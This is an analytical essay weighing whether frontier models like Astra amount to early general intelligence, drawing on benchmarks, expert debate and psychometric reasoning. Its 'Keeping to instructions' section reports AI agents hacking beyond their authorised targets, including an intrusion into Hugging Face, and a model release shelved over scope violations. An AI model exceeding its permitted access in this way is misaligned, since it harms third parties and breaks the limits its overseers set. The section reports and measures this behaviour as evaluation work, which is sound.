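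Most office workers fill in forms, update customer records and move figures between programs without special training. OSWorld 2.0 tests whether an AI system can do such work by operating a computer. On a part of the test that needs no internet access, OpenAI reports scores of 72.6% for Astra, 70.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI estimated by simulation that Astra needed about 40 minutes per task and Sol about 75.

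These scores include partial credit, so a system that gets seven tenths of the way through every task and finishes none would score 70%, the same as one that finishes seven tasks in ten and gets nowhere with the rest. Astra scored 72.6%, so it completed at most that share of the tasks, and possibly far less. The difference is large for a user, because somebody has to find and finish the missing part of a half-updated set of records. OpenAI published neither a completion rate nor a human score for these tasks, so we cannot tell from this result how close Astra is to an office worker.

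Astra's results on other work vary widely. It scored 95.9% on BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design, but on OpenAI's internal tasks it scored 50.0% in design and 40.9% in data science.

### Paid projects

*Remote Labor Index* (2025) describes a test of 240 real freelance projects, including animation, architecture and audio work, from 23 of the 64 categories of work on the platform Upwork. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the developers collected the projects from 358 freelancers, along with the client's brief, the files and the finished work. The freelancers took 28.9 hours on average, but the median was 11.5 hours because a few projects were very long. Human judges compare the AI system's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

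The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the test appeared in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The Decoder reports 16.1% for Fable 5 and a rise over about eight months. Some of the rise may come from the stronger harnesses that the Center for AI Safety gave the newer models.

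Anthropic's Fable 5 produced acceptable work on only 15.8% of the freelance projects, although half of them took 11.5 hours or less. That is much lower than one would expect from the 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours that an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, reached on METR's software tasks. Unlike METR's tasks, many freelance projects require video, sound or three-dimensional models, and a client may reject work for being ugly even if every file opens.

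The index compares Fable 5 with paid specialists, using different specialists for different projects, so its failures do not show that it is worse than an ordinary adult. Few educated adults could produce both an architectural drawing and an animation, and most would fail nearly all 240 projects. The index is much more relevant to the economic definition of AGI, though it probably overstates how close AI systems are to meeting it. It leaves out projects that require direct contact with the client, and a freelancer who could not ask questions or respond to complaints would lose a good deal of work.

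### Physical tasks

Neither the ten abilities nor the freelance projects cover physical work. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind, not the quality of its sensors and limbs. An ordinary adult can load an unfamiliar dishwasher or carry a sleeping child upstairs, but a system could score 100% on their definition without being able to do either. Results on a test of such tasks would depend on the robot as well as the model.

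The definition does include understanding how objects behave. IntPhys 2, a benchmark from Meta, tests whether a model can tell if the events in a video are physically possible. Khoja and Hiscott report that the best models of 2025 did only slightly better than chance. They expected models to improve at this with ordinary development, but noted that Yann LeCun and others think it may need more fundamental advances. OpenAI's announcement of Astra includes high scores on reading screens but no test comparable to IntPhys 2, so we can't tell from it whether Astra understands physical events any better.

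### Keeping to instructions

An employer also needs to know that a worker will stay within the limits of the job. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI then built an evaluation that gives a model a difficult or impossible hacking task and records whether it goes beyond the target it is allowed to attack. When tested without the public product's safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the target in 48% of cases and Astra in none.

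Within four weeks of that announcement, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the October release of Astra's next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the new model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. The two results are consistent because they concern different models, but they show that a perfect score for one version does not guarantee the same for the next, even when the same company trains both and is looking for the problem.

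On a broader set of computer tasks, which OpenAI chose to provoke misbehaviour, Astra caused unwanted outcomes in 2.4% of cases, compared with 22.0% for Sol, 11.5% for Claude Opus 5 and 9.5% for Claude Fable 5.1. A system with a 2.4% risk of failure on each ordinary task, independent of the others, would have about a 70% chance of failing at least once in 50 tasks. Astra's failure rate on ordinary tasks is presumably lower, since OpenAI picked these to be difficult. OpenAI did not test people on the same tasks, and employees also exceed their authority at times, so it is unknown how far Astra falls short of a typical employee.

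The ten abilities include no separate score for obeying restrictions. Hendrycks and colleagues place the closest item, applying a user's corrections over time, under memory storage. Better memory would help a system that forgets a restriction, but not one that remembers it and breaks it anyway.

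## Do these abilities together amount to early general intelligence?

Frontier models have proved new theorems and learned unfamiliar games, but they describe their own decisions unreliably and have no lasting memory without external notes. People who accept all of this still disagree about whether it amounts to general intelligence.

### The case for yes

The best-known argument that general intelligence has arrived is "Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear", which Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks published in Nature in February 2026. They informally define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego explains that they look for breadth across fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and for strong performance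 within each.

The essay's main argument is that fairness requires judging models by the same standard as people. No person can solve every problem or master every subject, yet we regard ordinary people as generally intelligent, so a missing ability should not disqualify a model either. We also cannot look inside other people's heads, so we judge them by what they say and do, and should judge models the same way. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes the essay's claim that "we credit individual people with general intelligence on the basis of much weaker evidence".

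The essay sorts the evidence into three levels. The Turing-test level requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert level requires gold-medal results at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman level requires revolutionary discoveries. The four scholars thought frontier models had reached the expert level, and that requiring the superhuman level for general intelligence would exclude nearly all humans.

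They also answer several objections. According to the "stochastic parrot" objection, a language model only recombines patterns from its training text, without understanding them. If so, they reply, it should fail on truly new problems, but models had already solved unpublished mathematics problems. This reply has become stronger since February, because Astra has disproved a conjecture that had been open since 1931. The essay answers other objections by comparison with people:

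| Objection: models... | The essay's reply |
|---|---|
| have no body | Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech |
| need far more data than a child | A chess master who took ten years to learn plays as well as one who took a single year |
| do not set their own goals | The Oracle of Delphi answered only when asked |
| invent facts | People have false memories and state them confidently |

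Some of these replies are weak. The chess comparison works only if intelligence means skill, because by Chollet's definition the slower learner is less intelligent. Will Conner, commenting at Daily Nous, objected that people who think intelligence requires a body usually mean that it requires feedback from an environment, which Hawking always had. Another commenter pointed out that a professor can usually identify the limits of their knowledge, which makes their errors easier to predict than a model's.

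Daniel Story objects that the essay defines general intelligence by what humans can do, then dismisses the demand for physical abilities as a bias towards humans. *Turing cycles* (2026) also criticises the essay for slipping from "general intelligence" to "AGI". The difference matters because a system could have some general intelligence, as a small child does, without reaching an adult's level. The essay's evidence supports this weaker claim better than it supports the claim in its title.

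Agüera y Arcas and Norvig made the weaker claim in 2023 in Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, which compared the models of the time to ENIAC, the computer of 1945. ENIAC was slow and unreliable, but people now recognise it as the first general-purpose electronic computer because its instructions could run in sequence, repeat and depend on conditions. The comparison shows that a system can be general-purpose before it works well. But computer scientists can prove which kinds of instruction make a computer general-purpose, and nobody has a comparable proof for intelligence. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran notes at Daily Nous that Turing had a precise idea of universal computation, and doubts that Turing would have applied it to intelligence.

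### What Brockman and Huang said about Astra

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at a briefing for Astra's launch on 3 September 2026 that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). He was vaguer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, calling AGI "almost this blurry thing" and saying that Astra, its predecessor or its successor would meet most people's threshold. He said OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise, but that it had not happened that way.

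Three days after the launch, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that Brockman used OpenAI's definition of AGI as systems generally smarter than humans, while Huang gave no definition. According to Information Age, Brockman also posted that ARC-AGI-3 was "now saturated". Neither man said which test or threshold would establish AGI.

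Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, and Huang's post also promised 400,000 more of its chips. Fortune (2026) reports that Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. Such an incentive would not make Huang wrong, but he offered little support for the claim besides his own authority. TechSpot (2026) adds that he had declared AGI earlier in the year, citing the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw.

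Two other OpenAI leaders spoke differently from Brockman. Chief executive Sam Altman had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki wrote that AI can only "simulate facets of human behaviour", according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*.

The consultancy Forrester classed Astra as an early form of AGI in *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. Its three criteria, as listed in Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?*, are learning, collaboration and building tools. Forrester's analysts conceded that Astra's learning lasts only for a session and that its collaboration is still unreliable, so Astra meets two of the three criteria only weakly.

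### Meaning, bodies and the physical world

The linguist Emily Bender denies that fluent text shows understanding. In a 2020 paper, she and Alexander Koller distinguished the form of language, such as marks on a page, from its meaning, the link between that form and what a speaker wants to communicate about something outside language. They imagined two people stranded on separate islands who send messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns which replies tend to follow which messages, and starts impersonating one of the people. Its small talk is convincing, but when the other person is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus cannot help because it has never connected the words with actual bears or sticks.

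Bender's argument has not held up well as a prediction of what models would be unable to do. Models now give sensible advice about situations they have never been in. Many also train on images, and reinforcement learning rewards them when programs they write run, which connects their text to something outside it. But Bender's main claim is about what meaning is, and good advice cannot refute that. Someone who defines AGI by performance, as Morris and colleagues do, can accept her account of meaning and still conclude that AGI has arrived.

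Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, questions whether "cognitive" intelligence can be separated from other kinds. In a 2024 essay in Science, she wrote that many researchers who study biological intelligence doubt it. Human thinking draws on physical and emotional experience, and people depend on their society and culture to think as well as they do. If she is right, the cognitive abilities that a definition of AGI keeps would not work in the same way without the physical and social abilities it leaves out. The recent proofs count against a strong version of this view, since a system without a body produced them. They don't show whether a system can also acquire practical judgment without a body.

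Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks that language models are the wrong starting point for human-level intelligence. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes of visual data, roughly as much as the text used to train a large model. From this visual data, the child has learned how objects move and what happens when someone pushes them, which text describes only in part. LeCun argues that planning requires a model of how the world responds to actions. He wants to train systems on video to predict abstract features of what happens next instead of individual pixels. Astra's success in ARC-AGI-3 shows that a language model can learn how a small grid world with fixed rules responds, but it is little evidence that one can do the same for the physical world.

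### Behaviour and mechanism

The Nature essay infers intelligence from behaviour. Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, objected at Daily Nous that an enormous look-up table with a stored reply to every possible conversation could pass any typed test without having any intelligence. He argued that when we judge a person by their answers, we also know that they have a human brain and are not reading the answers off a phone, and that taking this into account is sound reasoning rather than bias.

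No such table could exist, because with 30 characters to choose from, there are 30¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁴⁷⁷, possible texts of 1,000 characters, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A language model has far too few weights to store an answer to every question, so it must compute many of its answers. Maudlin considers the size irrelevant because the table shows that correct output is not enough for intelligence, and he is right about that. But he also says that language models prove an unintelligent system can be much smaller than the table. This assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

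In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Alfredo Vannacci (2026) makes a different argument about mechanism. Vannacci argues that nobody fully understands how human minds work, whereas engineers built language models and know that they work by predicting tokens. In Vannacci's view, token prediction is enough to explain a model's behaviour, so there is no need to add intelligence to the explanation.

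However, "predicting tokens" describes a model's task but not how the network performs it. When Anthropic's researchers replaced the "Texas" features inside Claude 3.5 Haiku with "California" ones, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. Any explanation of that change has to include an intermediate step in which the model identifies the state. Vannacci's standard also has the odd consequence that a chimpanzee, or any other creature, would lose its claim to intelligence once neuroscientists had fully explained its brain.

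Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus give evidence in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that similar behaviour can come from different processes. In one study, people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. They often reached the same verdict, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models gave confident answers. This difference matters in practice as well as in theory, because readers need to know which verdicts to trust.

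Other parts of their case are weaker. They cite an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. But this is a forecast, and firms can be slow to adopt even a very capable system. They also play down models' solutions to Erdős problems, arguing that some of the problems were obscure rather than difficult. Bloom chose the 68 problems in FrontierMath Erdős to avoid this objection, and Astra solved two of them under the benchmark's rules.

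### The Marcus–Brundage test

In December 2024, Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they list ten tasks and agree that success at eight would be strong evidence that a system is general. They describe four as tasks for ordinary adults, two for experts, and four at the limit of human ability.

| Level | Tasks |
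|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and explain its plot and characters; do the same for a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without invented facts; learn almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language specification |
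| The most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries; turn published proofs into a form that software can check |

If AI systems can do eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity. If not, Brundage will give $20,000. At these stakes, Brundage would break even on average if the chance of success were about 91% (20,000/22,000). A panel of judges will decide the outcome.

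Some of the tasks now look feasible. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 results are good evidence that a model can learn games, and Claude's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem suggests that a model could convert other proofs, though the test requires success on all 20 papers, which come from different areas. But a system that did all the ordinary and expert tasks and also converted the proofs would have completed only seven tasks, and would need to produce a prize-worthy book, screenplay or scientific discovery to reach eight.

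Almost no human could pass the test, so failing it would not show that a system lacks general intelligence. Forrester makes this objection, saying that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence. Passing would still be strong evidence, and the four tasks for ordinary adults are a reasonable test of *early* general intelligence on their own. The bet leaves out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, because Marcus and Brundage did not want it to depend on progress in robotics.

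### Comparing Astra with proposed tests

A week after Astra's launch, the AGI Society, which runs a research conference and journal on AGI, compared the model with tests that researchers had proposed over several decades. The society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) includes the Turing test, the Marcus–Brundage tasks and the Lovelace test, in which a system must create something its designers cannot explain from its design. It also discusses proposed tests in which a robot must make coffee in a stranger's house or a machine must do ordinary paid jobs.

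Astra had direct results on some measures, such as ARC-AGI-3, but for others, including the Turing and Lovelace tests, the only evidence came from earlier GPT models. According to Diario TI, the society concluded that the published evidence does not yet justify saying that Astra has reached AGI. That conclusion is about the evidence rather than Astra's abilities, since nobody had tried Astra on many of the tests. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales was more confident. He told Information Age that he would eat his hat if Astra could do every trivial thing an eight-year-old can, but he gave no example of one it could not do.

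### From strong parts to a general whole

Exams for people test only a sample of what they know. A law student who correctly answers 100 well-chosen questions can probably answer many others. The student can probably also read a map and remember yesterday's meeting, though the exam tests neither. We rely on these links between abilities when we call someone intelligent after a short conversation.

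Strength in one ability is a much less reliable sign of strength in others in models than in people. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing memories, a combination that is very rare in people. A model can also have the parts of a skill but fail to combine them, as Claude Opus 4.7 did in the paint-dipping game of ARC-AGI-3. Strong scores on reasoning, explanation and learning therefore do not show that a system can do a job that needs all three. Tests of whole projects are better evidence. Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

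The Nature essay is right that lacking one ability does not rule out general intelligence. But its argument that we credit people with general intelligence on "much weaker evidence" has a gap. A conversation with a person is stronger evidence than the same conversation with a model, because we can combine it with everything we already know about people.

### Human tests taken by models

A test measures the same ability in two groups only if equally able members of both have the same chance of each score. Psychologists call this measurement invariance:

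P(score | ability, group) = P(score | ability)

Contamination breaks this condition because it raises a model's score without raising its ability. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* describes Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's unintended cues. The article also warns that a test taker may look stupid only because the procedure is unfamiliar.

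The Turing test has this problem as well. In the San Diego experiment that Johnson cites, judges talked to a person and to GPT-4.5 and picked the model as the human 73% of the time. The figure would be 50% if they could not tell the two apart, so they were systematically mistaken about how people talk. The result also came from a prompt that told the model to play a particular character. Without the character, judges picked GPT-4.5 only 36% of the time, although the model was just as intelligent.

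Researchers can check for invariance by changing something that should not matter. In 2024, Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell used puzzles such as "if abcd becomes abce, what does ijkl become?", then repeated them with a shuffled alphabet. People did almost as well as before, but GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did much worse. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the models had trouble counting positions in the new alphabet, and that GPT-4 did about as well as people when it could count by running code. If so, the models' lower scores reflected trouble with counting, and the shuffled puzzles did not compare people and models on analogy. Newer reasoning models can write out the positions, so the result may not hold for them. Researchers would still have to work out whether a low score on any new test reflects the ability they meant to measure or some other skill the test requires.

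### A common factor across models

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this pattern with a general factor, *g*. In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac looked for a similar factor in 591 language models. Scores on their 12 tests correlated positively and yielded a strong general factor, and larger models tended to score higher on it. They left open whether the factor reflected intelligence or learned achievement.

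Other studies found somewhat different structures in models' scores. In 2023, a team led by Ryan Burnell analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found that three factors (reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling) explained the scores better than a single factor. In 2024, Yangjun Ruan and colleagues reported that one component accounted for about 80% of the variation in benchmark scores across roughly 80 models. Within each family of models, this component rose steadily with the logarithm of training compute.

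The usual equation for a single factor shows what these findings mean:

xᵢⱼ = λⱼgᵢ + eᵢⱼ

Here xᵢⱼ is model i's score on test j (relative to the average), gᵢ is the model's level on the general factor, λⱼ is how strongly the test depends on that factor, and eᵢⱼ is the rest of the score. Researchers estimate g from differences between models. Each model's g is a single number, which doesn't show how the model's parts work together.

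Suppose four companies each sell a package containing a chess program and a separate translation program, and companies with more money make both programs better. The packages score 20, 40, 60 and 80 at chess and 30, 50, 70 and 90 at translation. The scores correlate perfectly because both depend on the company's money, yet deleting the chess program from a package would not affect its translations. In language models, compute and training data could produce much of the correlation between abilities in the same way, and Ruan's results suggest that compute does.

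A reasoning mechanism shared by every model would not produce a common factor if it worked equally well in all of them, because it would create no differences between their scores and so no correlation. A common factor is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a shared mechanism. The same caution applies to people, and psychologists still disagree about what produces *g*.

Evidence that these abilities share a mechanism has to come from changing a single model. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the strongest patterns in the J-space, multi-step reasoning collapsed, but the model could still write fluently and recall facts. This suggests that only some abilities share a resource.

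### Combining results from different systems

The Nature essay treats "current LLMs" as a group. The Turing-test result came from GPT-4.5, while the gold-medal scores at the 2025 mathematics olympiad came from a version of Google's Gemini and an unreleased OpenAI model. The essay compares this group with individual people, arguing that no individual has every ability. A fair comparison would set one system against one person, or all systems against humanity.

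The same problem affected the claims about Astra. OpenAI disclosed its Navier–Stokes result within days of those claims, but the AGI Society points out that a more capable internal model had found the proof and that Astra only helped to formalise and verify it. Even within one company, a newer model is not always better at every task. Live Science reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis found Astra worse than GPT-5.6 Sol at customer support and scientific programming.

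Suppose one model can do five of ten tasks and another can do the other five. AI as a whole can do all ten, but neither model can do more than half. A program that sent each task to the right model would combine them into a single system that could do all ten. If the program chose correctly only 80% of the time, the system would complete eight on average, so a test of the system would also measure how well the program chooses. The system would still fail at tasks that needed both models' skills at once.

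Under the rules of Marcus and Brundage's bet, ten completely separate systems cannot win, but developers may adapt a system to each task using modest resources, for instance $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. This is sensible, because banning all adaptation would hold AI systems to a stricter standard than people, who also prepare for unfamiliar work.

### Help from a harness

Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on how much of its own thinking it could keep between moves, as Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* emphasises. Brockman told Stratechery that it matters little whether a system stores memories in its weights or on a scratchpad, as long as it can learn and adapt. Quattrociocchi and colleagues treat current models' dependence on human scaffolding as a reason not to call them generally intelligent.

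A harness that preserves a model's own reasoning is more like Hawking's speech synthesiser, which gave him a voice for his own words. One that contains a strategy for a particular game is more like Maudlin's phone, because the person reading answers off it is using someone else's knowledge. By this standard, Astra's higher score counts as its own, at least for the combined system that a customer would use. The choice of settings still needs disclosing. Live Science reports that OpenAI's announcement gave the score as 98.6% in a draft and 99.9% in the published version. Both figures appear in ARC Prize's results, for different levels of reasoning effort, so the headline figure was the best of several.

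Brockman also said that OpenAI had spent much of the year writing detailed instructions for its models, and that a number of these now make Astra's work worse because it finds better approaches without them. OpenAI has an interest in saying so, and he gave no figures. Outside testers could compare a system's results on unfamiliar jobs with and without instructions from people who know the work. If the instructions made little difference, that would be better evidence of generality than another high benchmark score.
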